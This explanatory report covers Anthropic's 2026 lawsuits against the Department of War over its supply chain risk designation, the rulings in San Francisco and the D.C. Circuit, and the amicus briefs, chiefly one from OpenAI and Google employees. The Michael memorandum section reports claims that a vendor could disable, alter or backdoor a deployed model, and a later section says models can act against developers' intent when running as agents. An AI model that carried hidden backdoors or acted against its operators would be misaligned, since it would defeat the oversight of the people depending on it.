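# Amicus briefs and industry support for Anthropic in its 2026 suit against the Pentagon

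## What was the dispute about, and what can an amicus brief do?

On 9 March 2026, the artificial intelligence company Anthropic filed two lawsuits against the United States Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025. Both are named *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Anthropic makes Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to write, analyze documents and, when connected to other software, carry out tasks on their own. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to give up two contractual limits on the military's use of Claude, one against lethal autonomous warfare and the other against mass surveillance of Americans. The designation is a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive information systems.

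People and organizations with no part in the contract then sent the courts written arguments, known as amicus briefs. They included Microsoft, technology trade associations, retired officers, 149 former judges, a group of Catholic theologians, and individual employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google. Nearly all of them supported Anthropic. The federal trial court in San Francisco ruled for the company, but the federal appeals court in Washington, applying a different statute, ruled against it.

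### From a $200 million agreement to a blacklisting

Most of the history is undisputed. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, set it out in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. The department granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and from March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers with fewer restrictions than the public product. In July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The two written usage limits applied throughout, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the department did with the model.

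The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department wanted to replace every restriction with an "all lawful uses" clause, which would allow any legal use of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. He offered more than once to help the department move to another vendor.

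On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. The dispute was also becoming public. That month Amodei published a long essay partly about the dangers of AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the same subjects with the *New York Times* on 12 February. Hegseth said the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

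The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires, and make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. Lin later remarked that these threats were hard to reconcile, because using the Act would imply that Anthropic was essential, while the designation would imply that it was a danger. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

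President Trump acted before the deadline, writing on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February that Anthropic was a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". He directed every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave the Department of War and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, in a post on X, Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal", ordered the designation, and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have barred a defense contractor from using Claude to run a customer service chatbot, an example Lin gave in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Neither man cited a statute. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and other agencies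 were cutting off Claude, and OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, after the posts, and Anthropic received them on 4 March in two letters citing two different laws. No one had applied the Section 3252 label to an American company before. The department's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when he sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here".

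### The Michael memorandum

The government's case for the designation rests on four pages that Michael wrote on 2 March, three days after the posts and one day before Hegseth signed. Lin found no other statement of the government's rationale in the record.

In the technical part of the memorandum, Michael wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation", that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the model could "drift", or degrade, as the company fed it new data. He wrote that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

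The rest concerns Anthropic's conduct. Michael said the risk grew from "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into an unacceptable threat. It rose, he said, when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when the company claimed what he called an approval role in operational decisions. He said Anthropic then used the talks for its own publicity and behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Finally, by his account, its leaders questioned, during active operations, a use of Claude that the existing contract allowed.

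Michael explained two of these charges in later declarations to the court. The "approval role" referred to a meeting on 4 December 2025, where he said Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If his account is right, that is a real operational concern, but it describes a way to get exceptions to the limits, not a general power over operations. The "questioning" was a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use in question.

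The technical argument fared badly in San Francisco. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that a deployed Claude model is static and that the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. A new version has to replace the old one entirely, and the department and its cloud providers test each version before anyone uses it in operations. The government eventually conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. It then relied on a narrower concern, that Anthropic might secretly build its "moral and policy judgments" into a model before handing it over.

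That fear is harder to dismiss, since nobody can tell how a large language model is disposed to behave by reading its code. But nothing in the record explained why the department's own testing would miss such tampering, and any AI supplier could in principle do the same. The only remaining concern specific to Anthropic was "trust", and the evidence for it was largely the company's public criticism. This is why so much of the litigation concerns a few phrases about the press. The government treated them as grounds for doubting a supplier, and Anthropic as an admission that the department was punishing it for speaking.

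Events after the designation also fit poorly with a fear of sabotage. In April, Amodei held talks with senior White House officials about working together on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, and according to news reports the National Security Agency was starting to use it. Lin thought the government had not explained this. The judges in Washington nevertheless gave Michael's reasons far more credit. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's account of the September opinion, the majority drew the department's reasons largely from an under secretary's memorandum and held that the department "had ample support for its conclusion".

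### Two statutes, two courts

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth had acted under two laws. One letter cited 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which grew out of a 2010 measure to protect military information systems. The other cited 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The laws differ in wording and scope, and they send challenges to different courts. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that under the 2018 law, a company that receives notice of its exclusion has 60 days to petition the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, with no trial court stage.

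The challenge to the Section 4713 designation went directly to three appeals judges, Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, as No. 26-1049. On 24 June the judges joined a later petition, No. 26-1162, to that case. The challenge to the Section 3252 designation went to Judge Lin as No. 3:26-cv-01996. This was the larger case, because Anthropic also challenged the President's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company, and named more than a dozen agencies as defendants.

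Because of the split, Anthropic could win before Lin in San Francisco and still be shut out of the department's systems, since that win could not lift the Section 4713 designation.

The dates below come from two entries in Clearinghouse, a public database of civil rights litigation. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* covers the Washington case, and *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* covers the San Francisco case.

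| Date (2026) | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Northern District of California | Judge Lin grants Anthropic a preliminary injunction |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | The panel refuses to suspend the Section 4713 designation but speeds up the case |
| 27 August | Northern District of California | Judge Lin grants Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | The panel rules against Anthropic, 2–1 |
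| 13 October | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic petitions for rehearing en banc |

A preliminary injunction blocks an action while the court decides the case. Summary judgment is a ruling without trial, available when the facts that matter are not in dispute. Lin issued her summary judgment ruling four weeks after a hearing on 30 July, which Parloff (2026) followed live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. She rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim and ruled for a few agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim steps.

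Who appointed the judges does not fully explain the opposite results. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* pointed out in April that President Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, who later formed the September majority in Washington. President Biden appointed Lin. But the first President Bush appointed Henderson, who dissented in Washington, and all three appeals judges had joined the unsigned April order against Anthropic.

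Neither case is finished. On 2 April, the government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Lin's, but did not ask for an emergency order to lift it. The Ninth Circuit put the appeal on hold to wait for the D.C. Circuit, and it was still open in October. Anthropic has asked the D.C. Circuit for rehearing en banc, meaning reconsideration of the panel's decision by the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the panel's reading gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's ruling.

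The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings for the executive. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, but they show that the full court is willing to correct its panels in this area.

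### The test for emergency relief

Amici filed their first briefs in a hurry because Anthropic was seeking temporary relief before either court could decide whether the designations were lawful. In San Francisco, it requested a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that freezes a situation until the court can hear the parties. If the court denied that, Anthropic wanted a preliminary injunction instead. At a video conference on 10 March, Lin scheduled a hearing on the injunction for two weeks later. On 11 March, Anthropic asked the court in Washington for a stay, which would have suspended the Section 4713 designation during the court's review.

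Judges decide a request for a stay by weighing four considerations, which the panel took from a 2009 Supreme Court case, *Nken v. Holder*, and listed in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026):

- whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it is likely to win;
- whether it will suffer irreparable harm, the kind that no later judgment can make good, if the court does not act;
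- whether a stay would injure the other side;
- where the public interest lies.

A preliminary injunction depends on nearly the same factors. When the opposing party is the government, courts combine the last two, on the theory that the government's interest is the public interest.

Lin found on 26 March that Anthropic would probably win and was suffering irreparable harm. She mentioned the amici when discussing the public interest. Two weeks later the panel in Washington considered the same factors but declined to address the legal questions, which it called "novel and difficult." It accepted that Anthropic would suffer some irreparable harm, since the company could not recover lost revenue from the government, but considered that harm mainly financial and saw no proof that the company's speech had been chilled during the litigation. The judges ruled against Anthropic because they gave more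 weight to the prospect of a court managing how the military obtains vital AI technology during a war than to "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company."

The two orders conflict less than the headlines implied. Lin expressly left the department free to stop using Claude and hire another vendor, but blocked the measures that went further. The D.C. Circuit was considering a narrower measure, which, as the court described it, did not stop contractors from using Claude in work for other customers. The court also believed that a stay would force the military to keep dealing with a vendor it did not want. But in weighing the harm to Anthropic's side, it considered little beyond the company's own losses, while many of the amici had written specifically to describe harm to others.

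### What an amicus brief is and where it can count

An amicus curiae, Latin for "friend of the court", is someone who is not a party to a case but submits a written argument about it. Amici bring no claims and cannot appeal. They also have no right to be heard, so they need the court's permission, called leave to file, or in many appeals the consent of the parties.

An outsider usually attaches the finished brief to the request to file it. Lawyers for the OpenAI and Google employees did so in San Francisco on 9 March, the day Anthropic sued. On 12 March Judge Lin gave amici supporting the injunction until 5 p.m. the next day to file, and those opposing it until 17 March. On 13 March she granted four pending requests together, including one from a group that supported neither side. In Washington some amici filed notices that the parties consented, while others asked the court for permission.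 The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology jointly filed *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), which contains a 461-word motion followed by the proposed brief.

The D.C. Circuit granted all the March requests in its April order. It later turned away two applicants, an individual with a one-page brief and an association that had missed the deadline. Permission to file is easy to get, so it doesn't show that a judge finds a brief persuasive. Amici also get fewer words than the parties. According to Clearinghouse's docket, Anthropic's brief in the main round of briefing in April was 12,890 words, and the longest amicus briefs with a recorded word count were about 6,500, half the limit for a party.

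An amicus brief is argument, not evidence. A company executive who describes how Claude works does so in a sworn declaration, which the other side can contest with its own declarations, whereas the lawyers who sign an amicus brief do not swear to its contents. In a suit against a federal agency, judges also normally test the agency's decision against the administrative record, the file of documents on which the agency acted. Judge Lin did look beyond that file, but this did not turn outsiders' assertions into evidence.

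One question the D.C. Circuit asked the parties in April was whether Anthropic can affect the functioning of its models before or after it delivers them. In an amicus brief, an engineer at a rival laboratory can explain how companies generally train and deploy such systems, which may help judges follow the evidence. But the parties had to establish what Anthropic itself can do to the copy of Claude on the Pentagon's network.

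Where outsiders can help depends on what the judge has to decide. The most obvious place is the public interest, since the parties are poorly placed to speak for anyone else. A closely related one is harm to third parties, because a trade association knows things Anthropic doesn't, such as which of its members have lost contracts or are rewriting their software. Outsiders can also help with a claim of First Amendment retaliation, which is government punishment of a person or company for protected speech. Part of the test is whether the government's conduct would "chill a person of ordinary firmness", so the reactions of other people in the field are relevant, and the Northern District of California cited amici on that point in August. Former officials and scholars can also tell a court why Congress passed a statute and how earlier administrations used it, which is legal argument and needs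 no sworn witness.

Amicus briefs have fewer ways to influence a case as it goes on. Courts weigh the public interest heavily when considering emergency relief, but it has no direct part in deciding whether a designation was lawful. By the summer, an amicus brief had to add something new about the statutes or the Constitution to be useful.

Filing an amicus brief is harder still at the rehearing stage, because amici in the D.C. Circuit must ask the judges for an invitation. In an unrelated case, 174 former judges asked for one to support a petition for rehearing, and a majority of the court's eligible judges voted to grant the petition (*In re Donald J. Trump*, order of 22 June 2026). Anthropic also needs a majority of the eligible judges to grant its October petition, and outsiders who want to support it need an invitation.

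## Who filed briefs, in which court and at what stage?

Outsiders filed at least 45 briefs supporting Anthropic between March and June 2026, and at least two more in October, after the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Two other briefs supported neither side, and one supported the government. The 45 briefs came from only 17 people, organizations and coalitions, most of which filed again at later stages of the litigation.

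The count of briefs is more reliable for Washington than for San Francisco. Clearinghouse's D.C. Circuit docket covers every filing up to 26 August, but its San Francisco docket lists individual filings only up to 16 March. Evidence of the June and October briefs comes from Judge Lin's August ruling, press reports and the filers' websites, so there may have been others.

### From the first day to the rehearing petition

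The OpenAI and Google employees, writing in their personal capacities, and a free speech coalition both filed on 9 March. The coalition's members were the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association. The Cato Institute's *Anthropic v. Department of War* sets out their argument that the government had retaliated against protected speech. Microsoft filed on 10 March, as did a group of retired senior officers and former service secretaries (the civilian heads of the armed services). The law professor Alan Rozenshtein filed on 11 March.

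Lin's *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) accepted all five briefs and let later amici file without asking permission. Seven more arrived on 13 March from the technology trade associations, the app developers' association ACT, former senior national security officials, Catholic theologians, a federal employees' union, a business association with a group of "values-led" investors, and the Abolitionist Law Center, which took neither side. That made eleven briefs for Anthropic, which Mealey's *Amici Largely Favor Anthropic As Parties Debate Injunction In Supply Chain Suit* undercounted as seven.

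In Washington, twelve briefs supported the request for a stay, all filed between 12 and 17 March. Nine came from groups that had already filed in San Francisco. The other three came from the ACLU with the Center for Democracy and Technology, 149 former judges, and a coalition of technology policy groups and writers, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The coalition argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic was likely to win on the existing record. The former judges argued that national security creates no exception to ordinary judicial review, according to their law firm, Gibson Dunn (2026).

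All twelve filed again on 22 April, when the court was considering whether the Section 4713 designation was lawful. The employees' brief was 3,282 words long in both March and April, and ACT's was 2,103 words both times, so they had probably changed little or nothing. The four trade associations expanded theirs from 2,459 words to 5,961. The American Federation of Teachers joined the investors' coalition, which argued that the department had exceeded its powers, according to the coalition's lawyers (Norton Law, 2026).

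Three new briefs arrived the same day. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, filed one jointly with the Institute for Security and Technology, and the Faith Family Technology Network filed another. The third came from the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation. According to its law firm, BCLP, the foundation argued that the government had violated the First Amendment and misread the statute at taxpayers' expense.

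At least seven briefs supported Anthropic's June request for summary judgment. The employees were among the first to file, as Briseño (2026) reported on 12 June in *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud*. According to MLex's *ACLU, others support Anthropic's US challenge to security risk label* (2026), the ACLU and its partners had filed by 24 June, arguing that AI companies have every right to warn about mass surveillance. Until then, the ACLU, the former judges and the taxpayers' group had filed only in Washington.

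Other amici probably filed briefs in June too. Clearinghouse's summary of the San Francisco case mentions "former federal officials" and "private companies" among the amici at this stage, without naming them. Its list of lawyers in the case includes Matthew Klapper, who filed Panetta's brief in Washington, so Panetta may have filed in both courts.

In October the Catholic theologians, Panetta and other former national security officials urged the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. They filed on a Tuesday, probably the 20th. The officials were probably the same group that filed in the spring. These filings may never become part of the case unless the court invites them.

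The table gives the day of the month each filer first submitted a brief in that round. A dash means no brief is known, and "c." marks an approximate date. Where a filer's argument is not clear from public summaries, the last column gives what it asked the court to do. The table leaves out the two applicants the D.C. Circuit rejected.

| Filer | San Francisco, emergency relief (March) | D.C. Circuit, stay (March) | D.C. Circuit, merits (April) | San Francisco, summary judgment (June) | D.C. Circuit, rehearing (October) | Side | Main point |
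|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google employees | 9 | 13 | 22 | by 12 | – | Anthropic | Blacklisting chills expert debate; unsupervised lethal weapons are risky |
| FIRE and four other free speech and technology groups | 9 | 12 | 22 | 17 | – | Anthropic | Retaliation for protected speech |
| Microsoft | 10 | – | – | – | – | Anthropic | Grant a temporary restraining order |
| Former service secretaries and retired officers | 10 | 12 | 22 | – | – | Anthropic | Grant preliminary relief |
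| Alan Rozenshtein | 11 | 13 | 22 | – | – | Anthropic | Suspend the government's measures |
| Technology trade associations | 13 | 16 | 22 | 16 | – | Anthropic | Designation disrupts contractors and procurement |
| ACT | 13 | 17 | 22 | c. 11 | – | Anthropic | Block the designation |
| Former senior national security officials | 13 | 16 | 22 | – | c. 20 | Anthropic | Anthropic's position strengthens the U.S. lead in AI |
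| Catholic theologians and ethicists | 13 | 16 | 22 | – | c. 20 | Anthropic | Anthropic's position fits Catholic teaching |
| Freedom Economy Business Association and investors | 13 | 13 | 22 | – | – | Anthropic | Department exceeded its powers |
| American Federation of Government Employees | 13 | – | – | – | – | Anthropic | Grant the injunction |
| Foundation for American Innovation and others | – | 12 | 22 | – | – | Anthropic | Anthropic is likely to win on the record |
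| ACLU, Center for Democracy and Technology | – | 16 | 22 | by 24 | – | Anthropic | Companies may speak out about AI surveillance |
| 149 former judges, Democracy Defenders Fund | – | 17 | 22 | 26 | – | Anthropic | No national security exception to judicial review |
| Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation | – | – | 22 | 16 | – | Anthropic | Violates free speech, misreads the statute, costs taxpayers |
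| Leon Panetta, Institute for Security and Technology | – | – | 22 | – | c. 20 (Panetta) | Anthropic | Anthropic's position strengthens the U.S. lead in AI |
| Faith Family Technology Network | – | – | 22 | – | – | Anthropic | Set aside the designation |
| Abolitionist Law Center and other rights groups | 13 | – | – | 24 | – | Neither | International law binds both sides |
| Joel Thayer, America First Policy Institute | – | – | 23 | – | – | Government | Officials, not vendors, set the terms of war |

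### One brief for the government, two for neither side

On 22 April, Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) stated that no amici had appeared for the department in Washington. The next day, Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), filed a 3,157-word brief supporting the department. The docket lists it under Thayer's name, but AFPI presented it as its own. *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026) summarized the brief as arguing that private companies should not be able to dictate the terms of war to the government. Other supporters of the department had until 6 May to file, but none did. AFPI later called its filing the "sole amicus brief supporting the government" in the Washington court.

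No brief supporting the government is known in San Francisco, but the evidence there is weaker. Clearinghouse's itemized list ends one day before the 17 March deadline for opponents of the injunction. The legal news service Law360 attached eight amicus briefs to its coverage of the injunction and labeled none as supporting the government, but that list is also incomplete because it omits the briefs from Microsoft and the employees. For June, neither the press reports nor the filers' pages mention a brief supporting the government. A brief may have been missed in either round, though it would hardly change the balance between the two sides.

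The two neutral briefs criticized both sides. The March docket lists the Abolitionist Law Center alone on the request to file the first, although Law360 described that brief as coming from several human rights and technology justice organizations. In June the center filed the second with Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights, the Dutch research group SOMO and Tech Justice Law. They argued that a ban on fully autonomous weapons does not go far enough, because human operators cannot meaningfully review AI targeting recommendations that arrive at such speed and scale, according to Tech Justice Law's *Tech and Human Rights Groups File Amicus Brief* (2026). They also accused both Anthropic and the Pentagon of treating AI as beyond the reach of the law, so counting them among Anthropic's supporters would be a mistake.

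### Who came back

Only four filers are known to have filed in every round from March to June: the OpenAI and Google employees, the free speech coalition, the trade associations and ACT. The Catholic theologians also filed in four rounds. They are not known to have filed in June, but they filed again in October.

Nine of Anthropic's eleven supporters in San Francisco in March also filed in Washington within days. The exceptions were the American Federation of Government Employees and Microsoft. Microsoft, the largest company to back Anthropic, submitted its brief with its request for permission on 10 March and filed it formally on 13 March, both in the first week of the case. It does not appear on the Washington docket through August or on Anthropic's own list of its supporters there. No June brief under its own name is known, though Clearinghouse's unexplained reference to "private companies"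 leaves some doubt.

That week was also when a quick ruling mattered most to Microsoft, because Lin had not yet blocked Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. Microsoft's later silence may mean only that the emergency had passed.

### Who stayed away

Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit in April that Google and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, were the only publicly held companies that owned 10 percent or more of its stock. Neither filed a brief in Washington, and neither is among the known filers in San Francisco. OpenAI did not file as a company either. Staff at Google and OpenAI filed under their companies' names, but no group of Amazon employees did.

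No defense contractor, the target of Hegseth's ban, filed under its own name in Washington. Trade associations represented companies in that position instead. The Northern District of California noted in August that these associations described their members' fears that the government could do the same to them without any findings or process. That fear may explain why contractors left the filing to associations, but some may have had no objection to the designation.

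No state government or member of Congress filed a brief in Washington. Panetta and the other former officials could describe how the government had handled such matters in their time, but no serving official joined them.

### The same lawyers for Microsoft and the trade associations

Crowell & Moring represented both Microsoft and the trade associations in San Francisco. Warrington Parker, a lawyer at the firm, filed both clients' briefs on 13 March. Three days later, two of his colleagues asked Lin for permission to appear for both clients. All five lawyers listed on the cover of the June brief by Industry Trade Associations (2026) had acted for Microsoft in March.

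Law firms often represent several clients with similar interests, so sharing lawyers is not evidence that Microsoft wrote or paid for the associations' briefs. But it makes the two filings weaker evidence of separate reactions within the industry than they seem to be from the different names on their covers. Microsoft's absence in June also means less, because the lawyers who represented it in March were still arguing for Anthropic's side on behalf of other clients.

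## What did the OpenAI and Google employees argue?

Within hours of Anthropic filing its lawsuits on 9 March, 37 employees of OpenAI and Google asked Judge Lin to accept a brief supporting the request for a temporary restraining order. They argued that the designation was an abuse of power that would hurt the American AI industry and discourage people who work in it from discussing risk. They also defended the two usage limits on technical grounds, which few of the other amici were equipped to do.

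### Who signed

The best-known signatory was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* also named three other Google employees: a software engineer, a research engineer and Kathy Korevec, a director of product at Google Labs. It named three OpenAI employees as well: Leo Gao, a member of the technical staff, a security engineer and a "forward deployed" engineer, who adapts the company's software to customers' needs. Newswav's *OpenAI and Google workers back Anthropic in legal battle with US government* added Soukaina Mansour, OpenAI's creative community lead. Each company employed four of these eight people, but eight is too few to show how the whole group was split.

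The employees held a range of jobs, which affects how much weight their technical claims deserve. A chief scientist or research engineer can speak with authority about how models fail, while a product director or community lead may know a lot about how customers use AI but is less qualified to speak about weapons targeting.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that all of the employees signed the brief in a personal capacity. Neither company joined it.

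### The Pentagon could have changed suppliers

The employees called the designation "an improper and arbitrary use of power". They argued that if the Pentagon no longer liked its contract with Anthropic, it could have canceled the contract and bought from another leading AI company. The designation went further by threatening Anthropic's business with companies that had no part in the disagreement.

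The facts in the Northern District of California's March order support the employees on this point. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. Both sides agreed in court that the department was free to stop using Claude.

Alex Irpan, one of the signatories, explained his reasons two days after the filing in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* (Irpan, 2026). He supported the brief even though he accepted that the government may choose its contracts and might not want restrictions that could weaken its control of operations. He agreed with the AI policy writer Dean Ball that the rational response would have been to cancel the contract and declare such restrictions unacceptable. Irpan considered the designation "an exceptionally retributive action which helps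 nobody".

The employees' prediction about the wider economy is harder to support. They wrote that punishing a leading American AI company would "undoubtedly" affect the country's "industrial and scientific competitiveness" (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*). By 9 March there was already evidence of harm to Anthropic. The court for the Northern District of California cited three deals, together worth more than $180 million, that collapsed just before closing, and worried inquiries from over a hundred business customers. But some customers, including a partner that replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, switched to competing AI tools. If an American competitor gains the business Anthropic loses, the national industry doesn't necessarily shrink.

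WIRED's *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic* reports that the employees also described unpredictability, which was a better reason for concern. If a dispute over contract terms can end in a blacklisting, every AI company has to treat government work as riskier. Some might avoid it, and others might accept terms they consider unsafe. This harm to the whole industry is plausible, but nobody could have measured it ten days after Hegseth announced the designation, so "undoubtedly" was too strong.

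### The effect on debate about AI risk

The employees wrote that the government's action "harms public debate on the risks and benefits of AI", as MLex's *OpenAI, Google workers back Anthropic's US challenge to risk designation* (2026) reported. They warned that it would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology, in a passage that Judge Lin later quoted.

Only a few companies build the most capable models, and their staff have much of the knowledge about how those models fail. If the government blacklists one of these companies after its leaders publicly discuss what its product cannot safely do, the others have a reason to keep their own staff quiet. Employees may also decide that speaking is not worth the trouble. The public then learns less about the risks, and so does the military, which needs engineers to say frankly when a model is unfit for a task.

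The signatories knew this subject most directly, since they were describing pressures on people like themselves. Irpan wrote that he had considered the possible repercussions for his career before signing, although he did not expect them to be large. But the designation had not silenced everyone. He and 36 others signed the brief, and nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees signed a separate open letter about military uses of AI.

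Those numbers cannot settle whether people are staying silent out of fear, because such people are hard to count. A legal claim of retaliation also doesn't require that everyone fall silent. Still, the employees gave the court an informed prediction in an unsworn brief. A sworn statement from a researcher who had withdrawn a paper or turned down an interview because of the designation would have been stronger evidence.

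### Why they opposed autonomous targeting

The employees' main technical claim was that the best AI systems then available "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". Targeting is fully autonomous when the system selects a target and attacks it without a person's approval. The claim does not apply when an analyst uses Claude to search intelligence reports and then makes a recommendation to a commander.

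Anthropic described the problem more fully to the Northern District of California, which summarized its account in March. A large language model can give answers that conflict with its developers' intentions or repeat mistaken judgments found in its training data. The danger grows when the model acts as an agent, carrying out a series of steps with little human supervision.

Supervision matters because it gives people a chance to catch a model's errors. An analyst can check a wrong answer against another source and discard it, but in a fully autonomous weapon, the wrong answer leads directly to an attack. An error rate that is acceptable for drafting reports could be intolerable for choosing whom to kill. Anthropic had concluded from its own training and testing that Claude could not yet do this work reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be.

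The government's own case gives the employees some support. If Michael was right in his memorandum that AI models are black boxes and easy to manipulate, an enemy might also manipulate a model that selects targets, and its operators might not notice. Michael was writing about an untrustworthy supplier, not about targeting, so his memorandum doesn't show whether the employees are right, but it makes their caution hard to dismiss as peculiar to Silicon Valley.

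Hegseth also praised Claude's capabilities, and Anthropic said its government customers had given it only positive feedback before the dispute. The department tested updates to the model extensively before deploying them in June and November 2025. This praise and testing are little evidence of how Claude would perform at autonomous targeting, because Anthropic's restrictions prohibited that use throughout the period. The government based its case on the position that the department, not a private company, should decide which tasks its AI tools can safely perform, rather than on Claude being ready for autonomous targeting.

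Testing the employees' claim directly would require data on how often a particular weapon misidentifies targets, how it performs when an enemy tries to deceive it, and how its errors compare with those of human crews doing the same job. Lin's summary of Anthropic's evidence gave no such error rates. The employees' claim was therefore an expert judgment about a type of technology, based on a well-understood way in which it fails. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that every autonomous weapon would perform worse than people.

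It was also a judgment about the systems available in March 2026. Better models could make it obsolete, so it is a stronger argument for a limit that the parties revisit as the technology changes than for a permanent one. Irpan did not want fully autonomous weapons to exist at all, a moral position that better engineering would not change. He argued separately that even people who accept such weapons should recognize that AI was not reliable enough for them.

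He could think of one exception, when a missile is already in the air and the only choices are to shoot it down autonomously or fail to react in time. Then an unreliable defense may be better than none, so the reliability a system needs depends partly on the alternative. Irpan noted that, by some accounts, the dispute began with a hypothetical question about automated missile defense. Michael had complained about having to call Anthropic in real time. If that call had to take place while a missile was approaching, his complaint would be serious, and the employees' general claim about reliability does not answer it.

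### How AI changes surveillance

In the same sentence of the brief, the employees wrote that AI systems "should not be available for domestic mass surveillance of the American people". They objected to autonomous weapons because the models are not good enough, but much of the danger of surveillance comes from models that work well. Their objection to surveillance was therefore about what the government should be allowed to do with AI.

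Irpan explained this in terms of friction. The US government already holds a lot of information about each citizen, but bringing it together takes work. Someone has to find the records, work out which ones refer to the same person, and interpret them. An agency might do this for a suspect in a serious investigation, but it could not afford to do it for everyone. A language model can read and compare documents faster and more cheaply than any staff of analysts. Irpan feared this would create a "trivially directable surveillance apparatus", one that officials could easily turn on anyone they chose.

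This can happen without any record being secret or illegally obtained. A person's address, travel, purchases and associates may each reveal little, but together they can show how that person lives. Some of this information comes from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data. According to a leaked Anthropic memo that Irpan described, the negotiations failed because Anthropic would not delete a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data", which covered information from brokers. If the memo is accurate, the surveillance dispute was about something more specific than the phrase "mass surveillance" suggests. An "all lawful uses" clause would let the Pentagon analyze any data it could lawfully buy and search.

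Anthropic also worried about Claude's reliability, according to the federal district court for the Northern District of California. It believed that Claude might retrieve far more information than an official intended and so accidentally break civil liberties laws.

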